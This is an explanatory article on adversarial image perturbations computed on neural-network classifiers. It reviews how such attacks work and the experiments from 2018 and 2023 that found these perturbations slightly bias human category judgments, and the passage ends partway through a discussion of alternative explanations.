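# Adversarial images that transfer to human observers

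## Adversarial perturbations and how human sensitivity to them is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, found by optimisation and meant to change how a classifier labels that image. The classifier is usually an artificial neural network, a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. The network can label a perturbed photograph of a bear "truck" while a person still sees the same bear with, at most, some faint noise. Such images attracted attention because they seemed to show that machine vision differs from human vision.

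Since 2018, however, several groups have reported that perturbations computed on networks also shift human judgments in the direction the networks predict. How much these reports reveal about human vision depends on the size of the perturbations and the participants' task.

### How an attack on a network works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign a different, chosen category. They made AlexNet, an early network for recognising objects in photographs, label a series of altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

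The search relies on gradients. A loss function measures how badly the network's output fits a given label, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. Training uses gradients to adjust the network, whereas an attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step:

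η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the loss and η the perturbation. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε, depending on the sign of its gradient, so that the loss for the correct label rises.

Their explanation of why small steps suffice starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the image has n values and the average size of a weight is m, the step above changes the total by ε·m·n. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. A random pattern of plus and minus ε changes the total far less because its contributions mostly cancel. With weights of equal size and 150,528 pixel values, a common input size for networks, the random pattern typically moves the total only about 1/388 as far. Deep networks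 are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

Later attacks take many small steps instead of one. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which each step changes every pixel value by 2 levels on the 0–255 scale. The procedure then brings any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

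An untargeted attack lowers the probability of the correct category, regardless of which label results. A targeted attack raises the probability of one category chosen in advance, called the target class. Targeted attacks are more informative for research on people because almost any damage to a picture will cause some mistakes, so a rise in errors is weak evidence that a person and a network share anything. A rise in the particular mistake that the network predicted is much harder to attribute to damage.

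### Transfer, and why attackers use several networks

An attacker needs a network's parameters to compute a gradient, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) note in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that no one can attack the human visual system with methods that require full access to the target. Experimenters instead compute a perturbation on one or more networks, then show the perturbed image to people to see whether it affects them too. The effect of a perturbation on a system other than the one it was computed on is called transfer.

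Szegedy and colleagues reported early on that perturbations made for one network also caused errors in networks with a different number of layers, and even in networks trained on entirely separate images. However, a network that misclassifies a perturbed image does not necessarily give it the target label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested both kinds of transfer with five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They chose 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations computed on a single network left the other networks correct on only 5–39% of the images. When targeted perturbations were computed on a single network, another network gave the target label in only 0–4% of cases.

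To remedy this, Liu and colleagues attacked an ensemble of several networks at once. They optimised each perturbation against four networks and tested it on a fifth, which now gave the target label for 11–46% of the images. These perturbations were also larger than the single-network ones, averaging about 30 levels rather than 23, but enlarging the single-network perturbations had not improved their transfer. The team also submitted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose networks and training data they did not know. By their own subjective judgement, it gave a label close to the target for 18% of the targeted images computed on an ensemble and 2% of those computed on one network.

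Ensembles help, but the reason is less settled. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one is roughly aligned with the others. But Liu and colleagues found that large ImageNet networks have nearly perpendicular gradients at a given image, although their category boundaries are in roughly the same places. This suggests that most of a single network's gradient is specific to that network, and that an attack on several at once has to find changes that affect them all. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tie transfer to solutions where the loss is flat, so that a slightly different network still gives the target label, and which are close to the best solution for each network separately. A visual clue comes from *Investigating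 Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), in which averaging the perturbations from many networks brought out a recognisable frog shape.

How far this reasoning extends to people is uncertain. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the rates were 38–46% when the fifth network was one of three with closely related designs. The rates were 24% and 11% for the two networks with other designs, and a brain differs from all five networks much more than they differ from one another.

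### Why researchers expected people to be immune

The expectation that people would be unaffected came partly from the idea of an adversarial perturbation itself. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that a tiny change cannot alter what an image depicts, so a good classifier should ignore it. They took human judgment as the standard from which the networks had departed. Goodfellow and colleagues added that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of the image file. The perturbations also looked meaningless. Elsayed and colleagues observe that people could find no recognisable structure in a well-known example, even when it was magnified.

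Differences between human vision and neural networks also suggested that adversarial images would be less likely to affect people. A network usually receives the whole image at uniform resolution, while human acuity is high only at the centre of gaze and falls off towards the edges. The brain therefore never receives fine detail from the periphery, which a perturbation may depend on. The visual cortex also has far more feedback connections than feedforward ones, whereas the networks under attack typically pass information in only one direction.

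Gaziv and colleagues estimate that human categorisation is also unaffected by random changes to an image up to a certain total size. They describe the prevailing assumption as an extension of this finding to *any* change of that size. The extension does not follow, because the arithmetic of the linear classifier shows that a system can withstand random noise and still fail on a pattern of the same size that someone has aligned with its weaknesses. According to Elsayed and colleagues, nobody had thoroughly tested the assumption before 2018.

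A theoretical argument suggests that people must be vulnerable to some adversarial perturbations. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) cite a claim by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it makes errors on noisy or naturally varying images. People do make such errors, but Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the perturbations that fool people would not necessarily be the ones that fool networks.

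Under two common definitions, no image could be adversarial for a person. The first defines an adversarial image as an image that a machine labels differently from people, and the second as an image whose alteration people cannot perceive. Elsayed and colleagues therefore count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the original picture. This works only if the perturbation is too small to turn the picture into a real instance of something else.

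### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Studies in this field limit perturbations in two ways. The L∞ limit, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change, on a scale of 0 to 255. The L2 budget limits the total size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values, on a scale of 0 to 1 for each value.

Converting between them takes one multiplication. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all, and the square root of 150,528 is about 388. If every value moves by the full ε, the L2 size is 388 × ε/255. Larger images give larger totals for the same ε:

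| Image size (pixels) | Number of values | L2 size at ε = 2 | L2 size at ε = 16 | L2 size at ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3.0 | 24.3 | 48.7 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 3.5 | 27.8 | 55.6 |
| 384 × 384 | 442,368 | 5.2 | 41.7 | 83.5 |

An L2 budget of 30 on a 224 × 224 image equals a root-mean-square change (a kind of average that gives extra weight to large changes) of about 20 levels out of 255. Gaziv and colleagues take human perception to be stable up to this budget. It is comparable to the larger ε values in the table, even though papers describe both a budget of 30 and an ε of 2 as small.

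The L2 sizes in the table are upper bounds, since ε only caps the change to each value and many values may change by less. If half of them change by 16 levels and the rest don't change, the L2 size on a 224 × 224 image falls from 24.3 to about 17. An L2 budget, in turn, sets no meaningful cap on individual pixels. A budget of 30 would allow 900 values to change by the entire range, enough to turn a patch of about 17 × 17 pixels from black to white. Two perturbations of equal L2 size can therefore look very different, one a faint texture over the whole picture and the other a conspicuous local mark. Image sizes also vary between studies and even within them. Veerabadran and colleagues used 256 × 256 pixels in four experiments and 384 × 384 in a fifth. The root-mean-square change is safer for comparing studies because it does not grow with the size of the image.

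### Measuring a human response

Experiments usually measure sensitivity with a forced-choice task, in which the participant must pick one of the offered answers. This is useful because the chance level is known. Someone who gets no information from the image will pick any given answer about 50% of the time when there are two options and about 11% when there are nine. With enough trials, even a slight departure from that rate is detectable. For two-way choices, the bias toward the target is the percentage of answers that agree with the perturbation minus the 50% expected by chance, so agreement on 54% of trials is a bias of 4 percentage points.

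However, a forced answer may not reflect what the person would say unprompted. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a task with ten category buttons and an eleventh marked "Cannot tell". The paper's reason for the eleventh button is that, without it, a lucky guess counts as recognition once a perturbation has destroyed most of the information in an image. That button suits a study of what people can recognise, but in a study of transfer it could hide the effect being studied, since people who lean only slightly toward one answer might well press it.

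Some experiments add a mask, a high-contrast pattern that appears right after the image and cuts short its visual processing. Elsayed and colleagues paired masks with brief exposures of roughly 60 to 70 milliseconds for two reasons. People classify clear photographs almost perfectly when they have time, so a small effect is easier to detect when a short exposure lowers their accuracy. A short exposure also limits the brain's feedback processing, which most networks lack, and so should make the brain's response more like a network's. However, a positive result from such brief exposures may not hold for ordinary viewing. Gaziv and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds with no mask. In all but one of their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues left the images on the screen until the participant answered.

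Any perturbation also makes an image slightly worse, and a worse image causes more errors whatever the pattern. To control for this, experimenters mirror the same perturbation before adding it to the image, which keeps its size and statistics but removes its fit to the image underneath. This flipped control works very well on networks. Elsayed and colleagues, who mirrored the pattern top to bottom, found that flipped perturbations produced the target label in at most 1.5% of cases on two networks held back for testing, against 57–89% for unflipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues flipped the pattern top to bottom in one experiment and left to right in another. They consider the left-to-right flip stricter because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the upper and lower halves do.

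Flipping the perturbation is a less complete control with people. A perturbation that follows an animal's contours may cover the parts that identify it, while the mirrored version falls on the background. The two versions can also differ in visibility even when their statistics match, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that their unflipped images looked more distorted than the flipped ones. A gap between the two conditions shows that the pattern's placement affects people's responses, but to show that people respond to the target class, an experiment needs answers that favour one specific category.

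### Three questions that the tasks answer

Experiments that all report transfer to humans have asked their participants for rather different things.

Asking whether the person names another category is the most demanding test and the closest human counterpart to what happens in a network. The correct answer is among the options, so a switch to the target class means that the perturbation has outweighed the evidence of the original picture. More options make the test stricter, because a participant with only two cannot report that the picture looks like some third thing.

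Some tasks test whether people lean toward one category when they are forced to choose and the original picture does not determine the answer. The participant may have to call an aeroplane either a cat or a dog, or decide which of two altered versions of one photograph looks more like a cat. A consistent preference shows that human vision registers some information in the perturbation, but not that anyone mistook the aeroplane for a cat. The same participant might label the picture correctly every time if "aeroplane" were an option.

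One test is whether a person can guess how a machine would label an image. A participant can succeed without misperceiving the image, by noticing a texture or an outline and working out which label it might have triggered. Success therefore shows that people can see and understand the features driving the network, but it doesn't show that they make the same error.

Whether a response reflects a perceptual leaning or a guess depends partly on the instructions. In their untimed experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to use their own perceptual judgment, but also told them that their responses would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task. Some participants may have tried to predict the machine's responses.

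## The 2018 experiment with brief, masked images

Elsayed and colleagues presented their experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. Participants saw each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second and then chose between two labels. An exposure that short leaves little time to work out how a machine might label a picture, so the answers probably reflect what people thought they saw.

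The slides for a talk on the study, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), present the hypothesis that a perturbation that works on many different networks probably alters features that human vision also uses, and should therefore influence people too. To test this, the team needed images that transferred as widely as possible between networks, and wanted those networks to receive roughly the same visual information as a person.

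### Making the images

The photographs came from ImageNet, which has many categories that most people could not name, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". The team merged some of these into six familiar classes in three pairs: cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. A network's probability for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for all the breeds in that class. The team also removed photographs that people could sort by overall colour or brightness, such as those of pets on large green lawns, which almost all showed dogs.

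They computed each perturbation on an ensemble of ten networks with six related designs. The attack raised the geometric mean of the ten probabilities for the target class:

P_ensemble ∝ (P₁ · P₂ · … · P₁₀)^(1/10)

A single very low value pulls a geometric mean down further than an ordinary average, so a perturbation had to work on every network to score well. For the main adversarial images, the team kept only those that all ten networks assigned to the target class. One of the two networks held back for testing had trained partly on adversarial images. These two networks labelled 96–100% of the clean photographs correctly, but only 6–17% of the adversarial ones.

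Each network in the ensemble sat behind an artificial retina, a layer that blurs an image more and more towards its edges. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, the preprint of the study, describe how it works. For a point at distance d from the centre of the image and a viewer at distance D from the screen, the layer computes the angle between the point and the centre of gaze:

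θ = arctan(d / D)

The images were 15.24 cm wide and participants sat 61 cm away, so the middle of each side was about 7° from the image's center and the corners were about 10° from it. Most of each image therefore lay outside the small central region where human vision is sharpest.

The next step uses measurements from macaque monkeys to estimate the smallest gap between two points that the visual system can resolve at a given angle θ. This gap grows in proportion to θ until it reaches a ceiling. The layer converts the gap into pixels and suppresses any pattern whose wavelength is shorter than twice the gap. It does this by making several copies of the image, each blurred to a different degree, and interpolating between them pixel by pixel.

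Every step is differentiable, so the attack's gradient passes back through the blur to the original pixels. Fine detail near the edges has little influence on the networks' output, so changing it does little to help the attack. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the layer and the ensemble both helped the images transfer to people, but Veerabadran and colleagues later could not detect a reliable benefit from the layer.

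The perturbations were large by the standards of attacks on networks, with an ε of 32, or about an eighth of the full pixel range. People could see them on the screen. Elsayed and colleagues wanted perturbations large enough to have a good chance of transferring, but small enough that the original class was still obvious to anyone with time to look. They also compressed the photographs to pixel values between 40 and 215 so that the perturbations would not push any value off the scale. This reduced each picture's contrast range by almost a third, making ε about 18% of the remaining range.

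### What the participants did

Thirty-eight people took part, all from the researchers' institute but not involved in the team's projects, according to Veerabadran and colleagues. Each person sat in a dim room and looked at a cross in the middle of the screen for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. A photograph then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten random masks of 20 milliseconds each. After the last mask, the participant had 2.2 or 2.5 seconds to press one of two buttons, labelled "cat" and "dog", for example. The next trial began at the same time however quickly the participant answered, so participants had no incentive to rush.

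The team used short exposures and masks to reveal small effects and limit feedback in the brain. They measured the actual exposure times with a light sensor and found them accurate to within 4 milliseconds.

Each session used one pair of classes, and most people did sessions with more than one pair. Thirty-five people sorted cats and dogs, 24 sorted spiders and snakes, and 32 sorted broccoli and cabbage. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

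The button for each class changed from session to session, and a conference reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues asked whether some errors might come from pressing the wrong button. Labels beside the buttons and practice trials with long exposures and feedback reduced this risk. Any remaining slips should have been about equally common in every condition, because participants did not know which kind of image would come next.

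### Four conditions

The experiment compared four kinds of image. The table uses a session with cats and dogs as its example.

| Condition | Picture shown | Is the correct answer available? | ε | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A cat | Yes | None | Measures errors due to the short exposure alone |
| Adversarial | A cat with a perturbation toward "dog" | Yes | 32 | Tests whether the perturbation causes additional errors |
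| Flipped | A cat with the same perturbation upside down | Yes | 32 | Measures errors that any similar noise would cause |
| False | An aeroplane with a perturbation toward "dog" or "cat" | No | 40 | Tests whether the perturbation favours its target class |

The false condition provides the strongest evidence that the perturbation shifts answers toward a particular class. With only two buttons, every error on an adversarial cat is a "dog" answer, so a perturbation that merely made the cat harder to recognise would produce more "dog" answers even if it contained nothing dog-like. The flipped control does not fully exclude this explanation, because the upside-down perturbation may leave the cat's ears and eyes uncovered.

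An aeroplane is neither a cat nor a dog, so hiding parts of it gives a participant no reason to prefer either answer. A habit of pressing one button would not push agreement with the perturbation above 50% either, because the team perturbed equal numbers of pictures toward each class. Someone who always answered "dog" would agree half the time. Agreement above 50% therefore suggests that the perturbations made the pictures look more like their target classes to people as well as to networks.

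This argument has one possible gap. The team kept a false image only if at least seven of the ten networks gave it the target label. If this filter removed many pictures, the remaining "dog" images might have looked slightly more like dogs than the remaining "cat" images did, even before they were altered. Unperturbed versions of the same pictures would have revealed such a difference, but the experiment did not include them. The problem is probably small, because attacks of this size seldom fail on the networks they were computed on.

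### Choices between two wrong answers

In the false condition, participants chose the target class significantly more than 50% of the time for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. The differences between the pairs were also significant (p < 0.05). Elsayed and colleagues show the proportions in a bar chart without numerical values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

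This result shows that people do not treat such perturbations as meaningless noise. In the other conditions, a correct label was available, which could counteract the perturbation's effect.

### Accuracy when the right answer was available

Participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on clean or flipped ones. The paper's supplement lists how many participants showed each difference. The p-values in the last column give the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the perturbation's orientation made no difference.

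| Pair | Participants | Less accurate on adversarial than on clean images | Less accurate on adversarial than on flipped images | p-value, adversarial against flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 35 | 29 | 22 | < 0.001 |
| Spider and snake | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.05 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | < 0.001 |

For spiders and snakes, the difference between adversarial and flipped images only just reaches the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, even though this pair showed the strongest bias in the false condition. The pair also had the fewest participants, which may explain the weaker result. The two conditions also used different pictures, and a picture of a real spider contains evidence against "snake" that a picture of an unrelated object does not.

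The counts of individuals are weaker evidence than the p-values. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did worse on adversarial than on flipped images, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The figures are 15% for spiders and snakes and 2% for the vegetables. This calculation ignores the size of each person's difference, so it can miss a real effect. The published p-values come from averages over all trials, so people who completed 950 trials may have influenced them far more than people who completed 140. When Veerabadran and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2023, they still found more errors on adversarial than on flipped images, with a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

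The gap was far larger for the two networks outside the ensemble, which were 72 to 89 percentage points less accurate on adversarial images than on flipped ones. According to the slides, the boundaries between categories in human vision seem consistent with those of an ensemble of networks. This is true of the direction of the errors but hardly of their number. The slides also describe people as much more robust than networks, even when people have very little time.

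Another conference reviewer objected that dogs look like cats, particularly in a brief glimpse, so people might confuse them even without the perturbation. The flipped images largely address this objection, because participants saw the same animals and chose between the same two labels. However, all three pairs consist of things that people can plausibly confuse, which limits how far the result extends. A perturbation that shifts a hurried judgment from cat to dog might not make people mistake a cat for a truck.

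The effect also varied from image to image. In one example from the slides, two of seven people called a clean photograph of a dog a cat. All seven who saw the adversarial version called it a cat, compared with one of six who saw the flipped version. Such examples are weak evidence about a typical image because the team picked them for illustration and only a handful of people saw each one.

### Response times

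In the false condition, people answered fastest for spiders and snakes, more slowly for cats and dogs, and most slowly for the vegetables. People answered faster for pairs with a stronger bias, and Elsayed and colleagues report a correlation of −1 between bias and response time (p < 0.01). They suggest that people felt more confident when the perturbation had worked well. However, a correlation across three averages is weak evidence. The pairs differ in many other ways, and telling a spider from a snake may be quicker than telling broccoli from cabbage.

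Within each pair, the team also divided the trials into a fast, a middle and a slow third, and found a significant bias among the fast answers but not among the slow ones. The slides give p-values of 0.05, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31 for four of the nine groups of trials. The pattern fits the confidence explanation, but it would also fit a larger share of pure guesses among the slow answers. Finding a significant result in one third and a non-significant one in another also does not establish that the two thirds differ, especially when each contains so few of the trials.

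When the correct answer was available, people instead took longer over adversarial images than over clean or flipped ones in all three pairs, although only two of these comparisons were significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest an explanation for both findings. An aeroplane provides no evidence for "cat" or "dog", so a perturbation toward "dog" makes the choice easier. In an adversarial cat, the perturbation conflicts with the features of a real cat, which makes the choice harder. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no separate measure of confidence to test it.

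### Whether people with more time are immune

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their images fool people only when time is short. The published paper's title specifies "Time-Limited Humans", a qualification missing from the preprint's original title. According to the slides, transfer "mostly vanishes" when the images are shown for a long time.

The preprint bases a hypothesis about the brain on this conclusion. Unlike the networks, a person with time to look can draw on feedback between brain areas and on connections within them. These connections may make people more robust, and similar ones might protect networks. Alternatively, unhurried people may be just as vulnerable as hurried ones, but to different images, which an attack on one-directional networks cannot produce. Both explanations assume that unhurried people resist the images.

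The evidence for that assumption was slight. Part of it was the researchers' own impression that the perturbed pictures still showed their original classes, which they invited readers to confirm from the figures. This is a reasonable way to check that a cat has not obviously become a dog, but it cannot rule out a small change in people's error rate, and the effect under brief exposure was itself only a few percentage points.

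The other part was an email survey of 13 participants after the experiment. The reported result is for one photograph of a spider, perturbed toward "snake". Four of the six people who saw it briefly had called it a snake, but none of the 13 did when they had time to look. For this picture, the difference is too large to explain by chance. But the team had chosen it because it worked unusually well under brief exposure, and one picture cannot represent the whole set. Even for this picture, finding no errors among 13 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 20%.

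The preprint's opening figure is also a counterexample. It shows a cat perturbed toward "dog", and according to the caption, the picture has a strong effect even when people view it for a long time. A viewer who looks closely can still find the cat's white whiskers and the original outline of its head. Elsayed and colleagues presented this picture as an exception, but they had no measurements to judge how rare such exceptions were.

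A reviewer suggested measuring how people's performance changed with the time limit. This would have addressed the question directly, but the published experiment used only two exposures, 63 and 71 milliseconds.

Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, using 50 participants from an online platform. People chose the wrong animal for 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the flipped ones. This gap of 4.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (one-sided p of about 0.001). It falls within the range that the 2023 reanalysis gives for brief exposure, although the two experiments differed in their participants and viewing conditions as well as in the time allowed.

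The result contradicts the claim that extra time makes people immune to these images. But people answered correctly for 86.5% of the adversarial images, so the perturbations usually left the original animal recognisable. The error rate on the flipped images is high for a task as easy as telling cats from dogs. Noise of this size may have made some pictures hard to recognise even without a time limit, or some online participants may not have paid full attention. But inattention would raise the error rate in both conditions, so it would not by itself produce a gap between them.

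Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the perturbations may have hidden parts of the image that distinguish a cat from a dog, so they do not treat the extra errors as proof that people saw the target class. More viewing time would not reveal a feature, such as an ear, that the noise has covered. They suggest that some of the original 2018 effect may have the same cause.

The informal observations in the 2018 paper are consistent with both possibilities. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations sometimes broke up the edges of objects and sometimes strengthened edges or changed textures. Breaking an edge removes evidence for the original class, while a new texture may add evidence for the target. In a choice between "cat" and "dog", both would lead to the same wrong answer.

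The false condition remains the best argument that hiding does not fully explain the effect, because hiding parts of an aeroplane should not favour "dog" over "cat". But it used brief exposures and an even larger perturbation (ε = 40), so it does not show whether people would still prefer the target class if they could look for as long as they liked, or if the perturbation were small enough to be mistaken for ordinary image noise.

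## Choosing between paired images with no time limit

Five years after the brief-exposure study, Veerabadran and colleagues reported three experiments with smaller perturbations. On each trial, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen until they answered, with no time limit. The limit on pixel changes, ε, was 2, 4, 8 or 16, compared with 32 for the main adversarial images from 2018.

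The paper numbers these studies Experiments 2 to 4, after the 2018 experiment, which it counts as Experiment 1.

### Why the original object drops out

When people have time to look at a single photograph of an omelette, they answer based on the omelette, and a faint perturbation toward "cat" has no visible effect on their answer. Veerabadran and colleagues describe such an image as containing a strong signal from the original object and a weak one from the perturbation. The 2018 experiment reduced the influence of the strong signal by cutting the viewing time. Pairing leaves the strong signal intact, but people can't use it to choose between the images because both contain the same omelette.

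A simple model shows why. Suppose that a viewer's impression of how cat-like a picture is equals a contribution p from the photograph plus a contribution a from the perturbation. The choice between two versions then depends on

(p + a₁) − (p + a₂) = a₁ − a₂

and the photograph's contribution cancels. Human vision may not add signals this neatly, since the same perturbation can look different on fur and on a plain wall. But the original object still gives the participant no direct reason to prefer either version.

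The design also avoids a problem with the 2018 study's false condition, where the photographs perturbed toward "dog" might have looked slightly more like dogs before they were perturbed. That difference can't arise here because both images are versions of the same photograph.

### How the team made the images

The photographs came from two public collections, Microsoft COCO and OpenImages. The team computed the perturbations on an ensemble of six accurate networks trained on ImageNet. Each network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then converts these scores into probabilities. The team averaged the six networks' logits, which is closely related to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, as in 2018. They also calibrated the networks by rescaling their scores so that confidence better reflected accuracy. Without this step, a network that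 tended to produce large logits could have dominated the average.

As in 2018, the team merged ImageNet's narrow categories into familiar classes, this time nine: sheep, dog, cat, elephant, bird, chair, bottle, truck and clock. If Sᵢ is the averaged logit for narrow category i, the score for a broad class c is

S_c = log Σ_{i in c} exp(Sᵢ) − log Σ_{j not in c} exp(Sⱼ)

The first term combines the evidence for every category in the class, and the second combines the evidence for all other categories. The score is the difference between them, which is the logarithm of the odds that the image belongs to the class, so a score of 0 means a probability of 50% and a score of about 2.2 means 90%.

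To push an image toward class y, the attack minimises the loss J = −log P(y | X), where P is the probability that corresponds to this score. To push it away from the class, the attack minimises −log(1 − P(y | X)) instead. In both cases, it repeats two operations:

X̃ᵢ = Xᵢ₋₁ + α · sign(∇(−J))

Xᵢ = clip(X̃ᵢ, X − ε, X + ε)

The first line takes a small step of size α, and the second brings the image back within the limit ε, as in the 2018 attack. X is the original photograph. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this procedure as a simple extension of the one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues.

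The team then had to deal with the participants' screens. People took part online, with monitors of different sizes and at different distances and angles, and a perturbation that depended on exact pixel positions might have lost its effect. The solution came from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which optimises a perturbation over a whole range of transformations:

maximise E_t[log P(y | t(X′))], with no pixel value of X′ more than ε from X

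Here X′ is the altered image, t is a random transformation and E_t is the average over all such transformations. At each step, the attack draws a new transformation, applies it to the image and traces the gradient back to the untransformed pixels. Veerabadran and colleagues used rotations of up to 30 degrees, scaling to between half and full size, and shifts of up to a quarter of the image's width. Over many steps, changes that help under most transformations accumulate, while those that help only at one exact size and position tend to cancel. This may favour coarser patterns, which people can also see more easily, so the transformations could explain some of the transfer to people.

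Experiment 4 compares perturbations toward two different classes, such as dog and bottle. ImageNet has 120 categories of dog but only 7 of bottle, and this imbalance could have made one perturbation systematically different from the other. For each image, the team therefore chose a random subset of the larger class to match the size of the smaller one, which in this case meant using 7 categories of each.

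### Three kinds of pair

The experiments differed in the photograph and in what the team did to each copy of it. The table uses "cat" as the example.

| Experiment | Original photograph | The two versions | Classes in the questions | Participants | Average bias (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | Perturbed toward "cat"; perturbed away from "cat" | Cat, dog, bird, bottle | 389 | 3 to 5 percentage points |
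| 3 | Something other than a cat | Perturbed toward "cat"; same perturbation mirrored left to right | Cat, dog, bird, bottle | 396 | 5 to 7 percentage points |
| 4 | Neither a cat nor a truck | Perturbed toward "cat"; perturbed toward "truck" | Cat or truck, dog or bottle, elephant or clock, sheep or chair | 389 | 5 to 7 percentage points |

Each participant worked with one class, or one pair of classes in Experiment 4, so each class or pair was judged by between 90 and 101 people. The question above the images was "Which image looks more cat-like?", or the equivalent for another class. In Experiment 4, the question alternated between the two classes from block to block, so a participant might look for cats in one block of trials and trucks in the next.

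Participants, all in North America, answered at their own pace by pressing one of two keys. Each completed 104 trials, eight of which were attention checks with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog beside an unaltered cat. The task ended for anyone who failed one check in Experiments 2 and 3 or two in Experiment 4, and the team discarded that person's data. Careless answers are therefore less likely to be a problem than in the untimed cat and dog task described earlier, although eight checks cannot guarantee attention on the other 96 trials.

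### How large the bias was

In all three experiments, participants favoured the version that the networks' scores predicted (p < 0.001 in each). Averaged over the four values of ε, their choices matched the prediction on roughly 53–55% of trials in Experiment 2 and 55–57% in the other two. The bias varied in size between classes, but it was reliably above chance for every class or pair of classes analysed separately, so it doesn't depend on one favourable category.

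Experiment 2 produced the smallest bias, even though its question was the most natural of the three. This may be because a clear photograph of a cat already looks about as much like a cat as a picture can, so a perturbation can do little to increase the resemblance.

The bias grew with ε in every experiment. In Experiments 3 and 4, it also grew faster for some classes than for others. The same pattern in Experiment 2 fell just short of significance (p = 0.067). If people were responding to the perturbations, the bias should grow with ε. But a larger ε also makes an image look more distorted, so this growth does not show which property of the perturbations matters.

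The result at ε = 2 attracted the most attention. A change of two levels out of 255 is tiny, yet the bias remained significant in all three experiments after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.002, p < 0.001 and p = 0.002). In Experiment 4, participants agreed with the prediction on 52% of trials. If each person's 96 ordinary trials were divided equally among the four values of ε, a typical participant made 24 choices at ε = 2 and agreed with the prediction on about 12.5 of them, compared with the 12 expected from guessing. A difference of half an answer is undetectable in one person's data and shows up only when the choices of hundreds of people are pooled.

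In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein showed the audience a pair with ε = 2 and asked which image looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the predicted image, or a split of about 60 to 40. This effect is larger than the measured bias of 2 to 3% that he gave for ε = 2 in the same talk, but it comes from a rough count for a single pair, and people in an audience can see how others vote.

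At ε = 2 in Experiment 4, a network outside the ensemble favoured the predicted version on 85.3% of trials, about 35 percentage points above chance. People were about 2 points above chance on the same kind of comparison. This is fairer than comparing people's choices with a network's labels, because both take the same two-way test.

Veerabadran and colleagues consider inattention a minor reason for the gap. Participants who ignored the images would choose at random and pull the average toward 50%, but they would have to ignore the images on about 94% of trials to shrink a bias of 35 points to 2. Few people who answered that carelessly would have passed the attention checks.

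The paper suggests four differences between people and networks that might matter more. Networks learn from photographs that lack the richness of everyday visual experience, and they typically learn a single task, whereas people use vision for many purposes. Most networks also have no explicit representation of depth or of separate objects, and most lack feedback connections. For each difference, the paper cites research in which reducing it also made networks harder to fool. These findings make the explanations plausible, but Experiments 2 to 4 did not test any of them on people.

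### Explanations other than the target class

A preference for the predicted image might have a trivial cause, and each experiment leaves a different one open.

In Experiment 2, a perturbation toward "cat" might simply sharpen the picture, while one away from "cat" blurs it. Participants would then choose the sharper image as the better picture of a cat, and any other sharpening method would have had the same effect. This explanation is weak for Experiment 3, because sharpening a picture of a vase should not make it look more like a cat. The flipped control also gave both perturbations the same statistics.

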